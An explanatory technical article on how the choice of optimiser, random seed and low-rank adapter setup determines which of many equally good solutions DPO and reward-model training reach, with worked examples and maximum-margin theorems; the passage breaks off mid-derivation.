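# Solver bias in preference optimisation: how the optimiser and the random seed shape what a model learns

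## Preference training and why many models fit the same comparisons

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. Developers first pretrain the model on a large body of text, then usually fine-tune it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) before starting preference optimisation. To produce the comparisons, people, or another AI model used in their place, read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Each judgement yields a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

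Many settings of the weights usually fit a collection of such pairs equally well, and a training run ends at one of them. Solver bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach one particular solution among many that fit the data equally well. The term is not established, and most of the literature uses "implicit bias", "implicit regularisation" or "inductive bias of the optimiser". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, frames the problem as which of all the solutions with zero error gradient descent finds.

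A toy case has two weights, a and b, and one requirement, a + b = 2. Infinitely many pairs satisfy it. Gradient descent on the squared error ends at (1, 1), the solution nearest the origin, if it starts at (0, 0), and at (2.5, −0.5) if it starts at (3, 0). Both solutions have zero error, and they differ only because the starting points differ.

### From comparisons to a loss

The usual way to turn comparisons into a training signal is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward. Writing y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, the probability that a judge prefers y⁺ is

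P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the two-step procedure that grew up around this formula. Developers first train a reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new linear layer on top that outputs a single number. Its loss on each pair is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), which falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. The second step is reinforcement learning: the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point, so that training maximises

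average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the language model being trained, called the policy, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model before this training. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers sampled from π. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. It starts from the fact that, for any given reward, one policy maximises the penalised objective:

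π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley-Terry formula then contains nothing but the two language models. The DPO loss on a pair is

−log σ(m), with m = β · [log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))].

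The preference margin m measures how strongly the model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. For a reward model, the margin is the difference between the two scores. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, and the size of the gradient is proportional to σ(−m). This factor shrinks quickly as the margin grows but never reaches zero. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4.

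### Three update rules

Losses rank models from better to worse; an optimiser decides how to travel between them. Gradient descent subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient g from the weights w, with η as the learning rate:

w ← w − η · g.

A weight with a gradient a hundred times larger than its neighbour's moves a hundred times as far.

AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, removes most of that difference. For each weight it keeps a running average a of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and it divides one by the root of the other:

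w ← w − η · a / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w.

The constant ε prevents division by zero, and the last term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Because AdamW rescales each weight's step by recent gradient size, two weights with steady gradients of very different sizes move about equally far. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) treats AdamW as the baseline for judging new optimisers. The original DPO experiments used a close relative, RMSprop, which also rescales steps by recent gradient size.

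The newcomer is Muon, which works on a whole weight matrix W at a time. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a description of a faster way to run it, gives the rule. Muon accumulates gradients in a matrix M, adding each new gradient matrix G to a shrunken copy of the old total (M ← μM + G), and then takes the step

W ← W − η · polar(M).

Any matrix can be written as a set of input directions, a set of output directions and a strength for each matching pair. The polar factor keeps the directions and sets all the nonzero strengths to one, so a weak pattern in the gradient moves the matrix as much as a strong one. The rule makes sense only for matrices. PyTorch, a library many developers use to train models, restricts its version of Muon to the two-dimensional weights of hidden layers and leaves biases and embeddings to a standard optimiser, so a "Muon run" normally uses two optimisers. *Can Muon Fine-tune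 Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) points out that most open models are pretrained with Adam. Until then, work on Muon had dealt almost entirely with pretraining.

If a loss had a single lowest point and nowhere else for training to settle, well-tuned runs of all three methods would end up there (weight decay aside), and the methods would differ only in speed. When there are many lowest points, the methods may reach different ones. A theoretical analysis of DPO, *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026), approximates the model as linear in its weights and finds that the loss then favours a maximum-margin solution.

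### What a seed controls

Training also involves chance. A random seed is the number from which a program generates its "random" choices, and what depends on the seed varies considerably between kinds of training.

| Training | Random at the start | Random along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with a new output layer | The weights of that layer | Order of the pairs; dropout |
| DPO on all weights | Nothing | Order of the pairs; dropout, if switched on |
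| DPO with a low-rank adapter | Part of the adapter | Order of the pairs; dropout |
| Online reinforcement learning | Usually nothing in the language model | Order of the prompts; the answers that the model samples |

Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and adds to each chosen matrix a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices. In the common set-up, one thin matrix starts at zero and the other at random values, so the correction is zero and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. But the random matrix limits the directions in which the first updates can change the weights, and the seed determines those directions.

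The random seed affects less in plain DPO than in the other settings. The policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model, so every margin is zero, as Sasaki and Sato note. The loss on each pair is log 2, or 0.693, and each pair's gradient is weighted by the same factor of one half. Two runs with different seeds start from the same model and, without dropout, have the same initial gradient over the full dataset. They diverge only because they process the pairs in a different order. By contrast, two reward models with separately randomised output layers give different scores before training on any comparisons.

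In online reinforcement learning, the seed also affects the training data. A different seed leads the model to sample different answers for the reward model to score. Updating on those scores produces a slightly different model, which generates different answers in the next round.

All of these are post-training seeds. A pretraining seed fixes the initial weights and the order or sample of the data in the much longer run that produced the starting model. Someone who downloads a finished model cannot choose its pretraining seed.

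### Where the comparisons leave room

The most harmless way two reward models can differ and still fit the same comparisons is by a constant for each prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the differences between rewards, so it doesn't change any predicted preference. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it also doesn't change the optimal policy of the penalised objective. Two reward models that differ only in this way are equivalent in practice, so anyone comparing reward models has to remove the constant first.

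Missing comparisons matter more. Suppose that one prompt has four answers, and that judges prefer a to b and c to d but never compare answers across the two pairs. Raising the rewards of c and d by 1 leaves the loss on both comparisons unchanged. Yet the optimal policy depends on exp(r/β), so with β = 0.1 this increase multiplies the odds of c against a by e^10, about 22,000.

Real preference data have many such gaps. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) expect only one or a few judgements per pair of answers, while the policies have billions of parameters. A neural network computes scores from shared features instead of setting each one independently, so what it learns from comparing a and b also affects how it scores c and d. The comparisons may also leave open which features the network relies on, and the training procedure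 then influences which ones it uses.

For a pair that the model can fit perfectly, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.127 at margin 2 to 0.018 at margin 4 and 0.00005 at margin 10, so no finite margin is best. Fisch and colleagues analyse the extreme case where no answer occurs in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each answer. The ratio between chosen and rejected probabilities, relative to the reference model, then tends to infinity for every positive β, although the value of β can slow its growth.

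When judges disagree about a pair, the best margin is finite. If ten people compare the same two answers and eight prefer the first, the best margin is log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, and any larger or smaller margin gives a higher loss. With one label per pair, nothing in that pair's own data limits the margin.

### Two policies with the same loss

The DPO loss does not measure another difference between policies, as a single preference pair can show. The example uses β = 0.1 and two policies trained from the same reference model.

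| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability of the chosen answer | +1 | −10 |
| Change in log-probability of the rejected answer | −19 | −30 |
| Difference | 20 | 20 |
| Margin (0.1 × difference) | 2 | 2 |
| Loss | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Probability of the chosen answer | 2.7 times higher | 22,000 times lower |

The two policies have the same loss, even though policy A has learned to write the chosen answer more often and policy B has nearly stopped writing either answer. Since probabilities must sum to one, the probability that policy B took from those two answers has gone to others that nobody compared. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. It arises because shifting both log-probabilities by the same amount doesn't change the loss. They add that once the difference between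 the log-probabilities is large enough, the loss gives the model no incentive to bring the log-probabilities themselves back up.

Outcomes on the side of policy B do occur, and an ordinary gradient step can produce them. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive what one DPO step on one pair does to each answer. Let g⁺ be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability with respect to the weights, and g⁻ that of the rejected answer's. Up to a common positive factor, and for a small step, the log-probabilities change by

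chosen: g⁺·g⁺ − g⁺·g⁻, rejected: g⁺·g⁻ − g⁻·g⁻.

Suppose the model has just two weights, with g⁺ = (1, 0) and g⁻ = (2, 1). The chosen answer's log-probability changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and the rejected answer's by 2 − 5 = −3. Both fall, but the gap grows by 2, so the loss improves. This happens because the two answers depend on the weights in similar ways, so lowering the rejected answer's log-probability also lowers the chosen answer's. In a run with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, Jian and colleagues saw the chosen answers' log-probability rise slowly at first and then fall, while the rejected answers' log-probability fell throughout.

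They also sampled 500 responses from the same model to the question of what 11 times 12 is. They used five high-probability correct responses as chosen and five incorrect ones as rejected, and left the model's most likely response out of both sets. DPO raised the probability of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones, as intended, but it also raised the probability of the response that had been left out. One arithmetic question put to a half-billion-parameter model is weak evidence for a general rule, but it shows that training can make a response more likely even when that response appears in no comparison.

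Jian and colleagues conclude that DPO is highly sensitive to initialisation, by which they mean the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, with its existing probabilities and gradients, rather than the random seed. Their formulas contain no randomness, so the starting model, the pair and the step size determine the result. Their analysis supports the claim that different starting models can respond to the same pair in opposite directions.

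### The objection from the unique optimum

The derivation of DPO may seem to contradict this. For any reward r, the penalised objective has exactly one optimal policy, proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). If DPO optimises the same objective, policies A and B cannot both be optimal, and the optimiser should not affect which policy training produces.

The objection holds under ideal conditions. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) considers a finite list of answers, each with some chance of being sampled for comparison, where the preference probabilities are known and the policy can assign any probabilities to the answers. The DPO problem is then convex and has one solution, which any suitable optimiser will approach regardless of the seed.

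Actual training departs from those conditions in several ways. Nobody knows the reward function. Developers have only a finite sample of comparisons, and the formula gives one optimal policy for each reward function that fits the sample. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, object that both DPO and the two-step procedure treat the fitted reward as if it were exact. Both methods shift probability towards an answer that scores slightly higher than another, even when the evidence for its score is much weaker. The example of the four answers shows how large this shift can be when β is small.

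The larger gap is in coverage, which concerns answers that cannot appear in the comparisons. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and the penalised objective share an optimal policy but not their full sets of solutions. A policy that minimises the DPO loss still does so if its probabilities for the answers that can appear in comparisons are all multiplied by a common factor and the remaining probability is distributed over the other answers in any way. Policies A and B are related in this way on their one pair.

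Some models that fit the same comparisons are very bad. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) constructs a case with three answers, of which the reference model can produce only two. A policy can satisfy a standard accuracy condition for DPO on those two answers and still give probability to the third, which makes its KL penalty infinite and its value on the penalised objective minus infinity. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a milder version of the problem, in which the comparisons contain no really good answers and so may not identify the reward where it is highest.

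Guo and colleagues trace the problem to an incomplete regulariser in the usual DPO loss. They rewrite the loss for unlimited data as a term that rewards preferred answers plus a regulariser that compares the policy with the reference model across all pairs of answers. The usual implementation computes both terms from the labelled answers only. With the full regulariser restored, any optimal policy that exists must multiply the reference probability of every unlabelled answer by the same constant, and that of consistently preferred answers by a larger factor. This rules out policy B, because the probability of every unlabelled answer would have to fall at least 22,000-fold along with that of the chosen one, and the probabilities could no longer sum to one. Since no one can compute the regulariser over all possible answers, Guo and colleagues treat the unlabelled ones as a single answer.

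Reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty is less exposed to this ambiguity. The penalty is averaged over the answers the policy generates, so if probability shifts to uncompared answers, those answers are scored and the shift is penalised. But the scores come from a reward model trained on the same pairs, and any arbitrary offset between the scores of unlinked answers directly affects the policy.

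*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies policies too restricted to represent the true reward. Even with unlimited comparisons of every pair, what DPO learns in this setting depends on how often each pair was compared relative to the others. Some proportions lead to the desired policy, others lead to its opposite, and others leave the policy unchanged. Whoever collected the data chose these proportions, and their effect would persist with a perfect optimiser, so it should not be counted as solver bias.

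Finally, when a model can fit all the pairs, the optimum lies at infinity, so developers always stop training before reaching it. The model they end up with depends on the optimiser's path, the learning rate and the number of steps. Developers could choose when to stop by watching the loss on held-out comparisons, but Barla and colleagues regard that loss as only a loose proxy for the quality of the answers the model writes.

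Identity preference optimisation (IPO) can stop the gap between the preferred and rejected answers from growing without limit, because it replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that has a finite target. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives that target as 1/(2β), or 5 for β = 0.1, for the preferred answer's change in log-probability minus the rejected answer's. The target doesn't fix the individual changes, so +1 and −4 meet it exactly, and so do −10 and −15. More generally, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the ratio between two answers without holding either near the reference model. It adds that the optimal policy is not unique when there are too few constraints, "which is almost always the case".

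### How well the comparisons connect

Coverage comes in degrees, and Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, have a way to measure it for reward models. Take two scoring functions, f and g, that the model could represent. Ask how much they differ on the comparisons in the training data, and how much they differ on the answers that will matter at test time. Their connectivity degree is the smallest ratio of the two over all choices of f and g:

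λ = min over f, g of (mean squared difference between the margins of f and g on training comparisons) / (variance of f − g across test answers to the same prompt).

(Strictly, λ is an infimum, so the ratio may approach it without reaching it.) If λ is zero, two reward models can agree exactly or arbitrarily closely on every training comparison while scoring the test answers differently. For example, with the four answers above, let g be f with 1 added to the scores of c and d. The numerator is then zero and the denominator is not, so λ is zero. When λ is positive, Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound on the error in learned margins that is proportional to 1/λ.

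They first tested the measure on artificial data with 16 items, each serving as both prompt and answer. A small neural network supplied the true scores, and a second network of the same design learned from comparisons. They varied λ while keeping the true scores fixed by changing how the rejected answers were sampled, from very easy ones to very hard ones. Both extremes lowered connectivity. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. This is expected of a worst-case measure, since the pair of functions that the data fail to separate may have nothing to do with the true scores.

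The test on real data used reward models trained on four public preference datasets, with 10,000 pairs from each. Every reward model was a linear layer on frozen internal representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All of them were tested on the same questions from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, which a stronger reward model had relabelled. The figures are averages over five seeds.

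| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to the test set (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins of the four datasets but still outperforms the two with low connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to subject matter, since HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF lean towards safety questions and the test set does not. UltraFeedback, which has both large margins and fairly high connectivity, performs best. Four datasets are weak evidence, though. They differ in their prompts and judges as well as in λ, and the bottom two are in the wrong order, although the difference between them is close to the noise.

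Accuracy varied little between seeds in this experiment, with standard errors between 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points even where connectivity was lowest. Repeated runs can therefore give similar results even when many models fit the comparisons. A linear layer on frozen features has a convex loss, so different seeds cannot lead to separate local minima, and a single training procedure may produce nearly the same model each time. To detect this bias, an experimenter has to change the training procedure, because new seeds would not reveal it.

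## How gradient descent and Adam draw different conclusions from one comparison

Consider a reward model with two inputs, the accuracy of an answer and its length, and one weight for each. The score is w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × length, so the margin on a preference pair depends only on how the two answers differ. In the only training pair, the chosen answer is 1 unit more accurate and 0.2 units longer than the rejected one. The feature difference is x = (1, 0.2), and the margin is

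m = w·x = w₁ + 0.2w₂.

The gradient of the loss is −σ(−m) · (1, 0.2). The factor σ(−m) gets smaller as the margin m grows, but it multiplies both entries, so the gradient shrinks without changing direction. Gradient descent from (0, 0) therefore always moves along (1, 0.2), which keeps the length weight at a fifth of the accuracy weight.

Adam, which is AdamW without weight decay, divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's recent size. Both quantities are 0.2 times as large for the length weight as for the accuracy weight, so the 0.2 cancels. If the stability constant ε is zero, Adam changes both weights equally at every step, so they move in the direction (1, 1).

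In a new pair, one answer is 1 unit more accurate and 2 units shorter than the other, a difference of (1, −2). For each unit of accuracy weight, the model trained by gradient descent gives the more accurate answer a margin of 1 − 0.4 = +0.6, and the model trained by Adam gives it a margin of 1 − 2 = −1. The table shows both models when the training margin reaches 2.

| | Gradient descent | Adam |
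|---|---|---|
| Weights (accuracy, length) | (1.92, 0.38) | (1.67, 1.67) |
| Training margin | 2 | 2 |
| Training loss | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Margin on the new pair | +1.15 | −1.67 |
| Predicted chance that a judge picks the more accurate answer | 76% | 16% |

The training pair cannot settle the disagreement, because its chosen answer was both more accurate and longer.

Both results depend on the units, so they don't show that gradient descent is the sounder method. If someone records length in units a fifth of the size, the training difference becomes (1, 1) and the new one becomes (1, −10). Both optimisers then move along (1, 1), and both models favour the long answer.

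### A random starting point

Gradient descent only ever adds multiples of (1, 0.2) to the weights. Whatever part of the starting weights lies at right angles to that direction stays where the seed put it. To see the effect, write the weights as

w = c(1, 0.2) + s(−0.2, 1).

The second direction contributes −0.2 + 0.2 = 0 to the training margin, so the margin is 1.04c for every value of s. Training raises c and does not change s. At c = 2, the margin is 2.08 and the loss is 0.118, whatever the seed.

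The margin on the new pair is 0.6c − 2.2s. With c = 2, it is −1.0 for s = 1 and +3.4 for s = −1. Two runs with the same optimiser and data, and exactly the same training loss, therefore rank the new pair in opposite orders.

Longer training removes this disagreement once c exceeds 2.2/0.6 ≈ 3.67, where the training loss is 0.022. But c grows more and more slowly, because each step is proportional to σ(−m). Starting from c = 0 and taking small steps, gradient descent needs about five times as many steps to reach 3.67 as to reach 2. If the seed had given s = 3, c would have to pass 11, which takes nearly 2,000 times as many steps as reaching 3.67.

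A loss with a finite target makes the effect of the starting point permanent. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that replacing the logistic loss with a finite-margin loss changes what happens on separable data, where some setting of the weights gives every pair a positive margin. In the example, a squared loss with a target margin of 2.08 would stop c at 2, and the runs with s = 1 and s = −1 would disagree however long they continued. The two optimisers would also still disagree under this loss. With a target of 2 and a start at zero, they would end at the two solutions in the table.

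This effect depends on random initialisation, so it can occur in a reward model with a new output layer but not in DPO that trains all the weights.

### What the seed decides in a low-rank adapter

In DPO with a low-rank adapter, the seed affects what the model learns through the adapter's random matrix. The adapted weight matrix is W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices and A has r rows. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix, then by the chain rule the gradient is GAᵀ for B and BᵀG for A.

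Suppose that B starts at zero and that the entries of A are independent draws from a normal distribution, as in the usual set-up that *HRP* (2025) describes. The gradient for A is then zero on the first step, so A stays as it is, while B moves from zero to −ηGAᵀ. The weight matrix changes by

ΔW = BA = −η G AᵀA.

Full fine-tuning by gradient descent would have changed it by −ηG. The extra factor AᵀA discards everything in G except what lies along the r rows of A, and the seed chose those rows. (Implementations usually multiply BA by a constant, which changes the size of the step but not its direction.)

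In the two-weight example, a rank-1 adapter has a single row, A. One seed might give A = (0.6, 0.8) and another A = (0.8, −0.6). The first gradient descent step is proportional to (x·A)A, which is 0.76 × (0.6, 0.8) for the first seed and 0.68 × (0.8, −0.6) for the second. Both steps raise the training margin, but they change the margin on the new pair in proportion to −0.76 and +1.36, so changing the seed alone reverses which response the update favours.

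After the first step, the formula is still exact if A stays frozen, and *LoRA-GA²* (2026) bounds the error when both factors train. For a short run, the total change in W is proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps, and the error is at most proportional to the cube of that product. Early in a run, the change in W therefore stays close to the directions set by the seed. Replacing gradient descent with AdamW changes the step in B, but every row of BA is still a linear combination of the rows of A.

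Averaged over many seeds, AᵀA is a multiple of the identity matrix. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) uses this to show that the expected change is, to leading order, proportional to the sum of the full gradients. Each training run uses only one draw of A, however. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) writes the update for a single draw as the full gradient G plus a noise term, G(AᵀA − I). If the entries of A have variance 1/r, the noise is typically √((n + 1)/r) times as long as the gradient, where n is the number of columns of W and r is the rank. With 4,096 columns and rank 16, that is a factor of 16. The adapter still learns, because the first step has a positive component along −G unless GAᵀ is zero.

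### Maximum-margin theorems

With many pairs, the weights no longer follow a straight line, but theorems describe where they end up. Suppose that the pairs have feature differences x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and are separable. The loss can then approach zero only if the weights grow without limit, so what distinguishes one run from another in the long term is the direction of the weights. The maximum-margin direction solves

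maximise the smallest of w·x₁, …, w·xₙ, subject to ‖w‖ ≤ 1.

The solution depends on how ‖w‖ measures size. The Euclidean norm is √(w₁² + w₂²), and the max-norm is the larger of |w₁| and |w₂|. Applied to the single pair (1, 0.2), they give different winners:

| Direction | Margin at Euclidean norm 1 | Margin at max-norm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2), gradient descent | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| (1, 1), Adam | 0.85 | 1.20 |

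Each optimiser thus found the best direction by one of the two measures.

This holds generally for gradient descent, by a theorem that Daniel Soudry and colleagues published in 2018. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) restate it for weight matrices in *From Spectral to Frobenius*. If the data are separable, the loss is logistic or exponential, and the learning rate is constant and sufficiently small, the direction of the weights tends to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction from any starting point. The weights grow logarithmically with the number of steps, which is why the effect of a random start fades so slowly in the example.

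With a second pair, the direction gradient descent takes early in a run can differ from its limit. Suppose the second pair's difference is (1, 0.5), so its chosen answer is also more accurate and longer. At the start both pairs have the same factor of one half, so gradient descent moves along their average, (1, 0.35). The pair (1, 0.5) gains margin faster, so its gradient shrinks sooner and (1, 0.2) increasingly determines the direction. In the limit the weights point along (1, 0.2), as they would without the second pair. Pairs that determine the limit, like (1, 0.2) here, are called support pairs.

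Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, prove the corresponding result for Adam. The smallest margin, divided by the max-norm of the weights, tends to its largest possible value, and if only one direction attains that value, the weights converge to that direction. The proof assumes that each step uses the whole dataset, that ε is zero, and that the running average of squared gradients covers at least as long a window as that of the gradients. It also assumes that every entry of the first gradient is nonzero and that the learning rate falls towards zero slowly enough for its sum to be infinite. The learning rate must also meet a technical condition, which common schedules satisfy.

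Adam also converges faster. When the learning rate falls as 1/√t, its shortfall in margin shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/4), whereas for ordinary gradient descent the shortfall shrinks only as 1/log t. Adam's steps stay large because its division cancels most of the decline in the gradient, as the two-weight example shows. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends the max-norm result to problems with more than two classes. It also proves the result for sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of that weight's gradient.

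Weight decay keeps the weights finite but doesn't change the kind of solution Adam reaches. In the example, AdamW stops moving each weight when the step η equals the decay ηλw, which happens at w = 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the weights settle near (10, 10), still along (1, 1). *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) summarises a more general result by Xie and Li for smooth models and losses. Any point at which AdamW settles satisfies the first-order conditions for the lowest loss under a cap on the max-norm of the weights.

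Gronich and Vardi extend the margin theorems from linear models to smooth homogeneous neural networks, in which multiplying all the weights by α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. If the direction of the weights converges and the learning rate decays at a suitable rate, Adam without ε tends to a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest max-norm margin. This direction may not be the best one overall, because the problem is no longer convex. The result does not directly apply to language models, because their normalisation layers and residual connections break the scaling rule, and preference training starts from large pretrained weights that it changes only slightly.

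### The stability constant and the batch size

The theorem for Adam sets ε to zero, but software uses a small positive value, which is 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the denominator √v + ε is practically constant, and Adam turns into gradient descent with momentum. Earlier work proved that Adam with a fixed positive ε converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction.

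Both results are correct, and Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, work out how long each one applies. Under full-batch Adam with a small ε, the weights first come close to the max-norm solution. The steps later become gradient-like, but by then the weights are large and the steps are small, so the direction of the weights hardly changes. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, the steps become gradient-like after a number of iterations proportional to the square of log(1/ε). Reaching a fixed Euclidean margin larger than any max-norm solution attains takes a number of iterations that grows as a power of 1/ε. If the learning rate falls as 1/t, that number grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε.

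They checked this on eight artificial datasets, each with 64 examples and 128 features, using values of ε down to 10⁻¹¹. At the smallest ε, they measured the weights when the steps already differed from pure gradient steps by only about 6%. On average, 83% of the gap between the max-norm and Euclidean solutions remained.

In the two-weight example, with ε = 10⁻⁸, a constant learning rate and no momentum, Adam moves almost exactly along (1, 1) until the training margin is well above 10. The steps then turn towards (1, 0.2), but the ranking of the new pair changes only at a margin of about 41. Reaching that margin takes roughly 600 million times as many steps as reaching a margin of 18, so the max-norm result is the relevant one for any practical run on this example.

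Batch size is a more practical concern. *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) studies Adam when it processes one example at a time in a fixed cycle. The running average of squares then combines the squared gradients of individual examples, which cannot cancel each other the way the gradients themselves can.

Suppose two pairs have differences in accuracy and length of (1, 1) and (1, −0.8). At the start, the full gradient is proportional to (2, 0.2) in size. Full-batch Adam divides each entry by its own size and so moves along (1, 1). One-example Adam, when its average of squares spans many passes, divides 2 by √(1² + 1²) and 0.2 by √(1² + 0.8²). Over one pass it moves along about (1.41, 0.16), which is nine times as far in accuracy as in length. The mixed evidence on length therefore has little effect, as in gradient descent.

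Baek and colleagues prove that batch size can completely change the limit Adam tends to. If all the entries of each example have the same absolute value, as in (3, 3, −3, −3), the loss goes to zero and the learning rate falls at a suitable rate, then one-example Adam tends to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction, while full-batch Adam tends to the max-norm one. On other data, one-example Adam's limit depends on the examples. In a test with ten random points in 50 dimensions, it ended nearer to the Euclidean solution than full-batch Adam did, but did not reach it.

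Other optimisers are less sensitive to batch size. At any batch size, stochastic gradient descent keeps its Euclidean limit, and Signum, which steps by the sign of a running average of gradients, keeps the max-norm limit if the average is long enough. Preference training normally uses small batches, so knowing that a run used AdamW isn't enough to predict that it tends toward the max-norm solution.

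### Muon and the spectral margin

If the example's two weights form a matrix with one row, Muon moves in the same direction as gradient descent, (1, 0.2), because the polar factor of a single row is that row rescaled to length 1. The two methods move in different directions only when the gradient contains several patterns of unequal strength.

Suppose a reward model has a 2 × 2 weight matrix W and is trained on one comparison whose feature difference is diag(2, 1), the matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The margin is 2W₁₁ + W₂₂. Gradient descent from zero moves along diag(2, 1). Muon with an exact polar factor replaces the singular values 2 and 1 with ones, so it moves along diag(1, 1). For a new pair with difference diag(1, −1.5), the margin is proportional to 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 under gradient descent and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 under Muon, so the two models again disagree.

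The matching theorem for Muon uses the spectral norm, a matrix's largest singular value. Fan and colleagues prove that spectral descent, a version of Muon with an exact polar factor and no momentum, tends to the largest spectral-norm margin when the data are separable and the learning rate decreases suitably. Gronich and Vardi extend this to Muon with momentum on smooth homogeneous networks, under assumptions similar to those for Adam. When there are several weight matrices, their overall size is measured by the largest spectral norm among them.

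An exact polar factor takes a lot of computation, so Muon approximates it in practice. It divides the gradient matrix by its Frobenius norm (the Euclidean norm of all its entries) plus a stability constant, 10⁻⁷ by default. It then applies a polynomial to the strengths five times to bring them near one. Wu and colleagues prove that with a fixed number of repetitions and a positive stability constant, this version tends to the same maximum-margin direction as gradient descent. Their theorem covers full-batch training of linear models on separable data with a small enough learning rate, and a second version includes momentum.

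The mechanism resembles the one in Adam. When the gradient is far smaller than the constant, the division produces a matrix with tiny strengths. Each application of the polynomial multiplies a tiny strength by 3.44, so five applications multiply it by about 485. Every strength grows by the same factor, so the step is proportional to the gradient. At the default setting, this requires a gradient norm well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which in the diag(2, 1) example means a margin above about 23.

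Before that point, practical Muon can also differ from exact Muon. Wu and colleagues show that with the constant at zero and the usual five repetitions, the ratio of W₁₁ to W₂₂ lies between 5/9 and 3/4, so practical Muon gives the weaker feature the larger weight. The ratio is 2 for gradient descent and 1 for exact Muon. In simulations of 500,000 updates with a positive constant, the ratio moved towards 2, and did so sooner when the constant was larger.

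Wu and colleagues prove that Muon again tends to the largest spectral margin if it uses a different polynomial, a suitable learning rate and a number of repetitions that grows with the logarithm of the step count. They leave open whether this holds for mini-batches and nonlinear networks.

### DPO as a maximum-margin problem

A language model doesn't come with an accuracy weight and a length weight. Sasaki and Sato's analysis of DPO gets around this by treating the gradient of each margin as the feature difference. For pair i, they define

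Φᵢ = β · [∇ log π(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ) − ∇ log π(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ)],

evaluated at the starting weights. This vector has one entry for every weight in the model. If the weights change by a small amount Δθ, the margin is approximately Φᵢ·Δθ. The DPO loss then becomes the loss of the two-weight example, with Φᵢ in place of (1, 0.2) and Δθ in place of w.

Under gradient descent with very small steps, the change in the weights after time T is

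Δθ(T) = A₁(T)Φ₁ + … + Aₙ(T)Φₙ,

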